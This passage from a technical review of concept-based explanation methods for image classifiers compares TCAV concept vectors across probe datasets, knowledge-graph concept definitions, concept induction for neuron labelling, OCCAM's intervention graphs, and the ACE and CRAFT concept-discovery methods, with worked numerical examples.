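To test how much neuron labels depend on the particular images sampled, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 random resamples of one probe dataset and relabelled the neurons of a ResNet50 with each. Labels from Network Dissection were fairly stable, more so than those from a newer method that does not use the outlines of objects. Resampling is a much milder test than switching from ADE20k to Pascal, because it changes which images appear but keeps their overall statistics.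 If the labels survive resampling but about half do not survive the switch, sampling chance alone is unlikely to be the reason.

### What a different vector does to the score

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores computed from them. The two-neuron example shows how changing the vector can affect the scores. With the "striped" CAV (0.6, 0.8), three of the four zebra images had a positive sensitivity. Suppose a second probe dataset yields the CAV (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the first because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The network and the zebra images are unchanged, so the gradients stay the same.

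| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | −0.2 |

The TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so one user would report that stripes matter for zebras and the other that stripes have no consistent effect, although both examined the same network.

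The vectors may also fail as detectors. Suppose that in the second dataset, striped images have activations around (1.6, −1.2) and other images around (0, 0). The CAV (0.8, −0.6) separates them well, giving 2.0 for the striped images and 0 for the others. The CAV (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0 for the striped images, the same as for the others. Someone who tested this second CAV only on the dataset it came from would see high accuracy and miss the problem.

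Perpendicular vectors do not always fail in this way, and the earlier pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues report each vector's AUC only on its own dataset. Their results establish that the ADE20k and Pascal vectors agree little, but someone would have to test the ADE20k vectors on Pascal images, and the reverse, to learn whether they still detect their concepts there.

### Why the two datasets disagree

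Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different distribution of images, and they point to base rates, the share of images that contain each concept. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images (about 1,200) but 0.5% of ADE20k images (about 100).

A low base rate makes any measurement of the concept less precise. Yan and colleagues derive a margin of error for the AUC of a neuron or direction as a detector. With n images, a share ρ of which contain the concept, the measured AUC is within

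√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For dogs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.04 with Pascal and 0.14 with ADE20k, even though ADE20k has nearly twice as many images.

But a different base rate does not necessarily change the vector's direction. In a logistic regression that fits the data well, adding more dog photographs of the same kind changes the offset b but not the weights. The results for single concepts also suggest that base rates are only part of the cause. "Chair" is one of the 32 concepts (which do not include "dog"), and its base rates are similar, at 16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal, yet its two vectors have a similarity of only 0.034.

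The things that appear alongside a concept in the images may matter more. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. Pascal's tree farm images also include people, unlike ADE20k's. A vector for "bed" learned from Pascal can therefore reflect sleeping animals, while one learned from ADE20k can reflect lamps and curtains.

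In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation, that the concept's direction stays the same but the linear classifier fails to find it. Suppose stripes raise only the first of two activations, so their true direction is (1, 0). In one dataset, the lighting varies a great deal, which moves both activations up or down together. A classifier can cancel the lighting by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives a vector close to (1, −1). In another dataset, the foliage varies instead, which raises one activation while lowering the other. The classifier now does best by adding the two activations, which gives a vector close to (1, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, although stripes have the same effect on the network in both datasets.

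Pahde and colleagues call features such as the lighting "distractors". They recommend using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept as the concept's direction, which in this example would be close to (1, 0) in both datasets. To test this, they added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured each concept's true direction by comparing the same image with and without it. In every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were, although the classifier was better at separating the images.

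They also generated pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class, so the network had to rely on it. The TCAV score should then be far from 0.5. It was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks they tested when they used the difference of averages, but in only one of the three when they used linear classifiers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, so distractors may explain part of their low similarities, but probably not all. Averaging cancels only features that are equally common with and without the concept. If beds tend to appear with sleeping dogs, the difference of averages includes the dogs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that the two methods gave surprisingly similar vectors for Broden concepts, so the choice of method may matter less for those concepts than in Pahde's experiments.

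### Accurate detectors without the concept

Many papers use a CAV's accuracy on held-out images as evidence that it represents its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this assumption on 148 Broden objects. For "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that this classifier mistook for horse images, and trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other images without horses. On a balanced test set, the second classifiers recognised the original concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, even though their training images contained no examples of those concepts. The ordinary classifiers averaged 81%, and guessing would give 50%.

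The concept vectors seem to rely heavily on background. Images generated to match the "car" vector contained vegetation and pieces of road. The "building" vector often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. These cues work well in Broden, but they would cause errors if a library reused the vectors on images of indoor car showrooms or on aerial photographs.

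The ordinary vectors and those trained on mistakes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as further evidence that ordinary CAVs depend on such cues. This figure is less persuasive than the 74%, because the mistakes were the ordinary classifier's own, and a vector trained to find them would resemble that classifier's vector in any case. The vectors also carried some information about the concept. A small step along the "dog" vector raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes.

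### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network recognises toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers on a network's activations to recognise the concepts, then compared how well these performed with how well the scene classifier recognised scenes.

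The researchers measured average precision. For each image that contains the concept, they calculated what share of the images ranked at least as high also contain it, then averaged these shares. They adjusted the results to a common base rate so that rare and frequent concepts could be compared. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

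Another explanation method was used to pick the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes. In every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. For "water park", three of the five concepts were easier than the scene.

The comparison favours the classes, because the entire scene classifier was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier and sometimes little more than ten positive examples. The network may also detect toilets in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear classifier misses. It may therefore still rely on toilets, but the result shows that the available "toilet" detector is too poor to support the claim that it does.

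Weak detectors are a particular problem for a large library because their errors depend on the domain. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the images with dogs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. At Pascal's base rate of 12.0%, about 69% of the images it flags contain dogs. At ADE20k's 0.5%, only about 7% do, even if the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. AUC would not reveal the difference because it does not depend on the base rate.

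### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection uses all 1,197 concepts in Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people, recruited online, to tick the concepts they could see in a photograph from a list of only 8, 16 or 32. The ticks determined a score for each of four scene classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as the prediction of the network's output. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

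| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and ticking every concept correctly would always have given the right answer, because the researchers had selected photographs for which it did. Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, but did not make their predictions noticeably worse. Concepts had little advantage over plain examples, and the differences were small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points).

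The proposed limit of 32 concepts is based mainly on participants' preferences. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the network more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Nobody did the ticking task with more than 32 concepts, so the study does not identify a point at which performance collapses. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations.

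Even a loose limit on the number of concepts in an explanation is a problem for a shared library. A library for many domains has to be large, because street scenes and skin lesions have few concepts in common, so someone must cut it down to a few dozen concepts for each explanation. This is often done with a regression that sets most weights to zero, as in Baseline. But this method selected "ice rink" with one dataset and "plaything" with the other, so the choice of concepts again depends on the probe dataset.

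### A probe dataset close to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the network's training data. They propose measuring the similarity by resetting the network's last layer, retraining it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions, and recording how often it succeeds. The retrained layer reproduced the scene classifier's predictions 63.7% of the time with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. The rate was 89.3% for a concept bottleneck model of bird species, tested with images from the same collection as its training data.

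The test needs no concept labels, so a user can run it before paying anyone to label images. The paper describes the result as an upper bound on how much of the model an explanation from that dataset can capture. The result also depends on the amount of data, so ADE20k's larger size may explain some of its lead over Pascal. A high figure doesn't show that the concept vectors are right, because a probe dataset that closely matches the training data also reproduces its coincidences. For example, if nearly all the beds in the training data are in tidy bedrooms, nearly all the beds in a well-matched probe dataset will be too.

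The advice to choose example images that resemble the training data is sound for someone with one classifier and new images that also resemble that data, but it is hard to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels, so many researchers use Broden regardless of what their network was trained on. Their evidence about TCAV comes from one classifier and one pair of datasets, although researchers who define concepts with knowledge graphs have made a similar comparison between Wikimedia and Pascal VOC photographs.

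After a domain shift, the advice that the probe dataset should resemble the training data conflicts with the paper's main conclusion, which is that explanations hold only for images that resemble the probe dataset. A hospital that applies a classifier to photographs from a new camera cannot satisfy both conditions with one probe dataset, because the new photographs differ from the training data. Whether this matters in practice is disputed. Schwinghammer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for skin lesions, using fixed vectors.

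A user who wants one concept library for many domains can share the concepts' names and definitions across them. Under the remedy, however, each new training domain needs its own labelled examples and vectors, and the user has to check that "bed" means the same thing in each domain.

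## The case for defining concepts with knowledge graphs

Someone has to define "bed" if it is to mean the same thing in every domain. Example photographs define it poorly, because they leave open whether a cot or a sofa bed counts, and another user may choose examples that imply a different answer. A knowledge graph is a curated database of entities joined by labelled relations, such as "cottage is a subclass of house". Its advocates take the definition from this graph, which everyone can share, and use examples only to find the concept in a neural network.

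Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) make the general case for ontologies in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*. An ontology is a hierarchy of concepts with logical rules that restrict their use. An ontology of a university, for example, might include the rules that every professor is a researcher, and that if Mike supervises Bob, Bob does not supervise Mike. They argue that ontologies give different systems a common reference and let people make an explanation more general or more specific to suit its audience. Because people can formalise the same domain in different ways, as Confalonieri and Guizzardi acknowledge, someone still has to choose the definitions that an ontology makes explicit.

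### WordNet, Wikidata and ConceptNet

*Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) compares three general graphs as sources of concepts. One is WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary maintained by linguists and lexicographers. Each of its more than 100,000 entries is a set of words with one meaning, and most links between entries mean "is a kind of". The image collection ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so many entries come with photographs.

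Wikidata is the open, collaborative database behind Wikipedia and its sister projects. It has over 100 million items, but most are individual things such as people and places. Only about 23,000 are classes that could serve as concepts. Each item has a unique identifier, which distinguishes apple the fruit (Q89) from Apple the company (Q312). Wikidata also links its items to Wikipedia articles and to Wikimedia Commons, an archive of over 100 million free media files.

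ConceptNet covers common-sense knowledge, with over 200,000 concepts and more than 30 relations. Relations such as "UsedFor", "MadeOf" and "HasProperty" are better suited than a pure hierarchy to describing what a zebra looks like. Its contents come from volunteers, online games and expert sources, and need more cleaning. Tětková and colleagues remove duplicates, articles such as "the", and phrases of more than three words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used ConceptNet to choose concepts for some of their bottleneck models.

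### From the word "house" to a vector

Tětková and colleagues rely mainly on WordNet for the hierarchy and on Wikidata for the identifiers. Suppose a user wants to test the concept "house". The software lists several meanings: a building that people usually live in, an American medical drama, a genre of electronic dance music and the lower house of the United States Congress. The user picks the building and looks at some example images. If the images are not what the user had in mind, the user can move up the hierarchy to "building" or down to "cottage", "detached house" or "tree house". The user can also add sub-concepts, each with its own identifier, to make the examples more varied.

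The software then searches Wikimedia Commons for images that depict the chosen item, its instances or its subclasses. It found 3,918 images for "bicycle" and 31,158 for "cat", compared with 552 and 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a standard labelled collection. For language models, it takes sentences from the Wikipedia article on the concept and, if there are too few, from articles on its subclasses. The sentences are probably noisier examples than the images, since an article on cycling also contains sentences about other things.

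The last step is ordinary CAV training, usually with 200 examples of the concept and 200 random ones. The researchers did this in two image models, data2vec and ViT, and two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy was highest with 1,000 examples. With 30 or 50, it was fairly low for some concepts and varied from layer to layer. Many TCAV users work with only a few dozen images, so the supply of free examples is a practical advantage.

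### Which kinds of carrying over improve

Tětková and colleagues first kept the concept examples fixed and drew ten sets of random examples. The vectors for one concept had an average cosine similarity between 0.59 and 0.86, depending on the model and the concept. The researchers consider this highly robust, but it is less impressive given that half of the training data never changed. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.62, the average for "sport" in ViT, are still 52 degrees apart. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, warn that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept. A graph defines "house" but provides no standard set of things that are not houses, so it does not remove this dependence.

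In the next experiment, the researchers learned vectors for "bicycle", "bottle", "cat", "potted plant" and "sheep" from Wikimedia images and tested them as detectors on Pascal VOC. Ramaswamy and colleagues had not included this test of detector transfer. In the later layers, accuracy on Pascal VOC was 65–85% for pretrained models and 73–97% for models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracy on Wikimedia images was 80–90%, and guessing would give 50%.

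The researchers also learned vectors for the same five concepts from Pascal VOC and compared them with the Wikimedia vectors. The table shows the result alongside their other comparisons for image models.

| What differs between the two vectors | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random examples | 0.62 to 0.75 | 52° to 41° |
| The photo collection, pretrained models | 0.15 to 0.35 | 81° to 70° |
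| The photo collection, fine-tuned models | 0.2 to 0.5 | 78° to 60° |
| The concept (two kinds of fruit or of motor vehicle), pretrained models | 0.28 to 0.43 | 74° to 65° |

Vectors for two different fruits from one collection were about as similar as vectors for one concept from two collections. This comparison is rough because the rows cover different concepts and layers, but it agrees with the high similarity that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found between "sink" and "toilet". The first row also provides part of the control missing from the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Redrawing the random examples changes a vector much less than changing the collection does, so sampling error from the random examples cannot explain most of the disagreement.

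These results show that two vectors can point in quite different directions while at least one of them still works on the other's data. The hypothetical vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) did this too, and gave opposite explanations. Tětková and colleagues did not calculate TCAV scores, so it is unknown whether the Wikimedia and Pascal vectors would also give conflicting explanations of a prediction.

It is also unclear how much the graph contributed to the good detection, because the experiment has no comparison with images from a plain web search for a word such as "cat". Wikimedia vectors scored higher than Pascal vectors for four of the five concepts, but each was tested on its own collection, and one collection may be easier. The five concepts are also favourable cases, since ImageNet has classes for several kinds of cat and bottle. "Ceiling" and "rock", for which Ramaswamy and colleagues also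 compared vectors, are less distinct.

Another experiment tested whether the vectors follow the structure of the graph. The researchers learned a vector for each of "sport", "fruit", "motor vehicle" and their sub-concepts, over a hundred in all. They then drew groups of three sub-concepts, two from one family and one from another, such as apple, berry and minivan, and recorded which two vectors were most similar. By chance, any given pair would be the most similar a third of the time. Pairs of fruits and pairs of motor vehicles were the most similar about 90% of the time, pairs of sports about 60%, and unrelated pairs about 10%.

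The networks therefore group these concepts roughly as people do. The match is weaker for sports, perhaps because they are a much broader category. But shared surroundings in the photographs could produce the same pattern even if the networks had not learned the categories, since minivans and tow trucks both appear on roads. The result for language models is harder to explain this way, although articles on related subjects also share vocabulary.

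Of the four kinds of carrying over, knowledge graphs help library reuse the most. A library can store the identifier for "cat" instead of a fixed set of vectors, and a team with a different network can use it to retrieve images and learn its own vector for the same meaning. Detector transfer was fairly good, though perhaps not because of the graph, and vector agreement remained low. The experiments did not test explanation stability, which concerns one fixed vector and new inputs, and a better concept definition would not guarantee it.

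### Concept induction: finding a description for a neuron

Tětková and colleagues start with a concept and look for it in the network. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University instead starts with a neuron and searches a graph for a concept that describes it. The method, concept induction, takes a set P of images that activate the neuron, a set N of images that do not, and a knowledge base K. It looks for a logical expression E that follows from K for every image in P and for none in N.

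Suppose that six images have the following labels:

| Image | Labelled objects | Excites the neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cottage, tree | yes |
| 2 | tower block, car | yes |
| 3 | villa, dog | yes |
| 4 | car, tree | no |
| 5 | dog, sofa | no |
| 6 | car, crosswalk | no |

No single label appears in all three images that excite the neuron. But the graph records that cottages, tower blocks and villas are buildings, so "contains a building" is true of images 1 to 3 and false of images 4 to 6. If no expression separates the two sets perfectly, the software ranks the candidates by coverage, the share of images that the expression sorts correctly:

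coverage(E) = (images in P for which E holds + images in N for which it does not) / all images in P and N.

"Contains a building" scores 6/6 = 1. "Contains a cottage" scores (1 + 3)/6 = 0.67, and "contains a tree" scores (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5.

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a ResNet50V2 that sorts ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene. They examined the 64 neurons in the last layer before the output. Their knowledge base was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, far more than Broden contains. They linked each image to the hierarchy by looking up the names of its labelled objects, and accepted only exact matches.

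Neuron 1 had a maximum activation of 10.90. Images with at least 80% of this value (8.72) formed the set P, and images with at most 20% (2.18) formed N. The best expression was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. An important strength of the method is that the researchers then tested this label on new pictures. They downloaded 233 pictures from Google Images with the keyword "crosswalk" and passed 186 of them through the network. The neuron responded to 88.7% of these, above the 80% required to confirm a label, compared with 28.9% of the pictures downloaded for other labels.

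They used the remaining 47 pictures for a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all pictures by activation and checks whether those for "crosswalk" rank higher than the others. The crosswalk pictures ranked much higher. Of the 64 neurons, 20 had a confirmed label, and 19 of these also passed this test.

The criterion for a response seems to be weaker than the paper says. According to the text, a picture counts only if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, and 43 of the 47 crosswalk pictures did so. But their median activation was 4.13, well below 8.72, so the stated criterion and the count cannot both be correct. The figures fit a threshold of zero. For all 20 neurons, the median activation for other labels' pictures is zero exactly when the neuron "responds" to fewer than half of them. A confirmed label would then mean only that the neuron's activation is rarely zero when the concept is present.

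Many of these neurons activate for most images. In the Mann–Whitney sample, the neuron labelled "lid, soap dispenser" responded to all the pictures for that label and to 80% of the others, so its activation does not reliably indicate a soap dispenser.

High coverage is not much of a safeguard either. If 10 images excite a neuron and 990 do not, an expression that is true of no image scores 990/1,000 = 0.99. A later paper on the same network, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), lists a neuron labelled "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999. The neuron responded to none of the 87 new pictures for that label.

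The 2024 paper also compares concept induction with two faster ways of naming neurons. CLIP-Dissect chooses from 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. The other method gives the language model GPT-4 the object labels of both sets of images and asks it what distinguishes them. Dalal and colleagues report 19 validated labels for concept induction, 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 12 for GPT-4. But the 19 is a count of neurons, two of which share the label "skyscraper", while the other two figures count each distinct label once. Counted by neuron, the results are 19, 8 and 25, which puts GPT-4 first.

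Concept induction still produces more informative labels, such as "night table". GPT-4 mostly produced names such as "bedroom" and "kitchen", which are the classes the network was trained to predict. Learning that a neuron responds to bedrooms does little to explain why the network recognises one. People can also trace how concept induction's logical search arrived at a label, which they cannot do with GPT-4.

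### Does concept induction carry over to other data?

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure with another scene dataset, SUN2012, and another network, InceptionV3. The researchers confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 passed the statistical test. Six of the 32 labels were "snowy mountain", which is almost the name of one of the network's ten classes. The procedure works on a second dataset, but the labels do not transfer to the new network's neurons.

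Labels may also be unstable within one network. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently* (2026) reports labels for the same dataset and type of network. Both papers label neurons 0 and 19 "snowy mountain" and include "skyscraper" in the label for neuron 16, so the researchers probably examined the same trained network. Yet neuron 9 is labeled "field" in one paper and "fence and central" in the other. Both labels count as confirmed, which is possible because neuron 9 also responds to well over half of the pictures for other labels.

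The pictures used to check a label can also reintroduce the ambiguity that the graph was meant to remove. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the method, reports that searching for "edifice" returned a model of watch, and that "base" returned everything from bed frames to military bases. Retrieving pictures by Wikidata identifier would avoid this. A change of domain also causes trouble. The crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1 were mostly computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K.

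All these experiments describe neurons by the objects in an image, although a neuron may respond to contrast, colour or the arrangement of lines. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi therefore built a graph from measurements of the image itself. Earlier work had shown that networks trained on pictures of crops and weeds can often classify a 20 × 20 pixel patch that contains little or none of the plant. Dalal et al. looked for the visual properties of such patches that excite individual neurons.

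The researchers calculated 338 numbers for each patch, describing properties such as edges and texture, and divided each number's range into intervals. For example, a patch with a value of 0.1225 on one texture filter belongs to the class "0.105 to 0.150". Concept induction then searched for combinations of intervals that distinguish high-activation patches from low-activation ones. The study covered five datasets, four networks, three depths and five patch positions.

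The researchers could test the resulting expression on new patches for 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a family of measurements. They accepted an expression if activation differed by a statistically significant amount between patches that fitted it and patches that did not, and if the fitting patch had the higher activation in roughly two out of three comparisons. They accepted the expressions for 13,164 pairs, or 27.4%. The average acceptance rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones. Edges (64.5%) and Gabor filters (60.9%), which measure oriented texture, had the highest rates, but the researchers tested both only in the middle layers, so depth may account for some of their lead.

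Success varied between datasets. Fractal measurements, which describe roughness, gave valid expressions for 17% of the tested pairs on cassava leaves and 60% on sugarcane. The definitions also do not carry over between datasets, because the researchers set the intervals from the lowest and highest values in each dataset and patch position. The second-highest interval for a texture measurement may therefore cover different numbers for cassava and sugarcane. Using the same intervals everywhere would avoid this, but all the patches in one dataset might then fall into a single interval. The researchers also make no causal claim. A neuron may respond reliably to rough textures without influencing the diagnosis.

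### OCCAM: building the graph from interventions

In *OCCAM* (May 2026), Russo, Giordano and colleagues build a graph from causal influence instead of using an existing one. They remove things from images, record how a classifier's outputs change, and assemble the records into a graph. The method needs only these outputs, so it also works for commercial systems whose activations are inaccessible.

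For each image, a language model that accepts pictures first lists the concepts it sees, such as "eye", "beak" and "feathers" for a parrot. A second model outlines each concept, and the method drops any concept for which this fails. A third model erases the outlined region and fills the gap with plausible background. The contribution of concept k to the prediction for image x is the resulting loss of confidence:

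s = f(x) − f(x without k),

where f is the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted. If the score for "macaw" is 0.90 before the feathers disappear and 0.30 afterwards, the feathers contribute 0.60.

The graph has nodes for classes, images, concepts and pieces of evidence. Each evidence node stores the contribution, the outline and the edited image. Edges record which concepts appear in an image, which class the classifier predicted for it, and which image and concept each piece of evidence belongs to. Users can query the graph for general findings, such as the average loss of confidence when feathers are removed from images classified as macaws, and can always trace such an average back to the individual edited images.

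Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which locates concepts using the classifier's activations. On Broden images with a ResNet50, removing one concept lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 47% with OCCAM and 44% with CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept lowered it by 94% with OCCAM and 84% with CE-FAM. OCCAM found usable regions in 99.6% of images, and CE-FAM in 82.0%. However, OCCAM matched the outlines people had drawn better than CE-FAM for one classifier and worse for another.

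In a test, removing one influential concept per image reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on one version of CLIP from 69% to 23%, and removing three reduced it to 7%.

These large effects partly reflect what OCCAM counts as a concept. For the class "macaw", the most influential concepts included "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw" itself, while "beak" and "eye" mattered little. Those influential concepts all refer to the whole bird, so removing any of them removes the macaw, and the classifier can be expected to stop predicting that class. For volleyball, one model appeared to rely on "youth", but the method can only remove youth by erasing the young people, so the loss of confidence may have nothing to do with their age.

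OCCAM has an advantage over a CAV for objects with clear outlines. A vector for "bed" may also include lamps and curtains, whereas erasing a bed leaves the lamps in place. The researchers also checked that the edited images as a group remain statistically close to the originals, which makes it less likely that poor editing caused the drops. But the average contribution still depends on the image collection. A classifier may need the bed in a close-up but not in a photograph of a whole bedroom.

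Russo and colleagues also had a language model write reports on five classes from the same evidence, supplied as plain text, a flat data file or the graph. Four language models and 30 online participants rated how well a set of images supported each report, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.31 for plain text, 4.23 for the flat file and 4.78 for the graph. The human participants rated the graph only 0.15 points higher than plain text, and with just five classes this is weak support for the graph format.

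The concepts in OCCAM's graph have no agreed definitions. A language model chooses the words freely, so "avian" and "tropical bird" become separate nodes, although WordNet or Wikidata could relate them. OCCAM therefore provides evidence about the classifier but lacks a shared vocabulary. Tětková and colleagues provide that vocabulary but do not establish whether the classifier uses the concepts.

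### A shared meaning is not a shared encoding

One fault in the comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues was that the two datasets' labels for buses did not match. A knowledge graph such as WordNet would have fixed this, because it lists "bus" and "autobus" under one meaning.

Most of the disagreement was not caused by differing definitions. Both datasets presumably mean the same thing by "chair", yet their vectors for it were almost perpendicular. The meaning of "cat" in Wikimedia and Pascal VOC is equally uncontroversial. A graph can record that a sheep is an animal, but most photographs of sheep still show grass, and adding sub-concepts makes the sheep more varied without necessarily changing the background. One still has to test the network to learn whether it represents sheep the same way in two domains.

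The graphs also have gaps. Tětková and colleagues had to exclude sub-concepts with fewer than 50 images or sentences, and "tow truck" barely qualified, with 128 images and 55 sentences. A concept without a common name, such as a particular arrangement of lines, may be missing. The Wikipedia hierarchy used for concept induction is larger, but its makers generated it with rules of thumb, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that it contains errors.

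Connecting data to a graph also takes work. The procedure of Tětková and colleagues requires a person to choose the right Wikidata item for every sub-concept. Concept induction matches names exactly, which is automatic but misses spelling variants and can attach an ambiguous word to the wrong class. It also needs images in which people have already labelled the objects. Computing time used to be another obstacle, because an analysis could require thousands of runs of an older program, DL-Learner, and a single run could take over two hours. The program that Hitzler's group uses for large hierarchies is 10 to 100 times faster but searches a narrower range of expressions. The 2024 paper recommends CLIP-Dissect or GPT-4 when time is short and a less detailed analysis is enough.

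For specialist fields, Tětková and colleagues suggest dedicated graphs, such as BioKG and PharmKG for biomedicine. Their own experiments use only everyday concepts, for which Wikidata leads directly to thousands of free photographs. Even if a medical graph defines "blue-whitish veil" precisely, a dermatologist still has to identify the veils in images, which come from particular clinics and cameras.

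## The case for letting the network supply the concepts

Concepts drawn from photographs or a knowledge graph are limited to those a person thought worth testing or recording, but a network may rely on patterns that nobody thought of. Advocates of concept discovery therefore extract recurring patterns from the network's activations and name them afterwards.

*CRAFT* illustrates the advantage with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet50 classified as "shovel". A heat map did not explain the mistake. CRAFT had extracted patterns from pictures that the network calls shovels, and the two that most influenced this prediction were dirt and the ski pants people often wear to clear snow. To find this with TCAV, an auditor would have had to think of ski pants and then collect photographs of them.

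### ACE: clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) presented ACE, the best-known early method. ACE cuts the pictures of one class into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations, and treats each group as a concept.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, by default takes 50 images of a class and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that both large and small things can form a segment. This gives about 7,250 segments. ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, fills the space around it with a uniform value, and records the activations in one layer. The tool then sorts the segments into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

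Some segments do not belong to any meaningful group, so ACE removes those that are unlike the rest of their cluster. For example, nearly every picture of a police van shows asphalt, so the asphalt segments form a coherent cluster, but ACE discards a segment of grass that appears in only one picture. TCAV then uses each remaining cluster as a set of concept images, and its scores rank the clusters by importance.

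The result depends on how well the segmentation and clustering work, and above all on whether segments with similar activations also look similar to people. *CRAFT* also objects that a segment can belong to only one cluster even if it shows two things, that the user has to choose the layer, and that the filler around each segment may affect the activations.

### CRAFT: factoring the activations

CRAFT uses rectangular crops instead of segments, which avoids the filler. It also chooses images by the network's prediction rather than the correct label, so the images for "shovel" include some that the network wrongly classified as shovels.

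The activations of n crops form a matrix A with one row per crop and one column for each of the p activations. CRAFT approximates A as a product of two smaller matrices, A ≈ UWᵀ, by solving

minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each of the r columns of W is a direction in the layer's activations and serves as a concept vector. Each row of U lists how much of every concept one crop contains. The method is called non-negative matrix factorisation because no entry may be negative, so a crop is always a sum of concepts and never one concept minus another. It requires a layer whose activations are never negative, which is common in image classifiers.

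For example, suppose that a layer has three activations and that three crops come from pictures of chain saws:

| Crop | Activations | Weight of (2, 0, 1) | Weight of (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw blade | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Tree trunk | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Blade in front of a trunk | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The two directions reproduce all three crops exactly. A person looking at the highest-weighted crops for each direction would probably name the directions "blade" and "trunk". The third crop contains both concepts, which ACE's clusters could not represent. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps W fixed and calculates only the weights.

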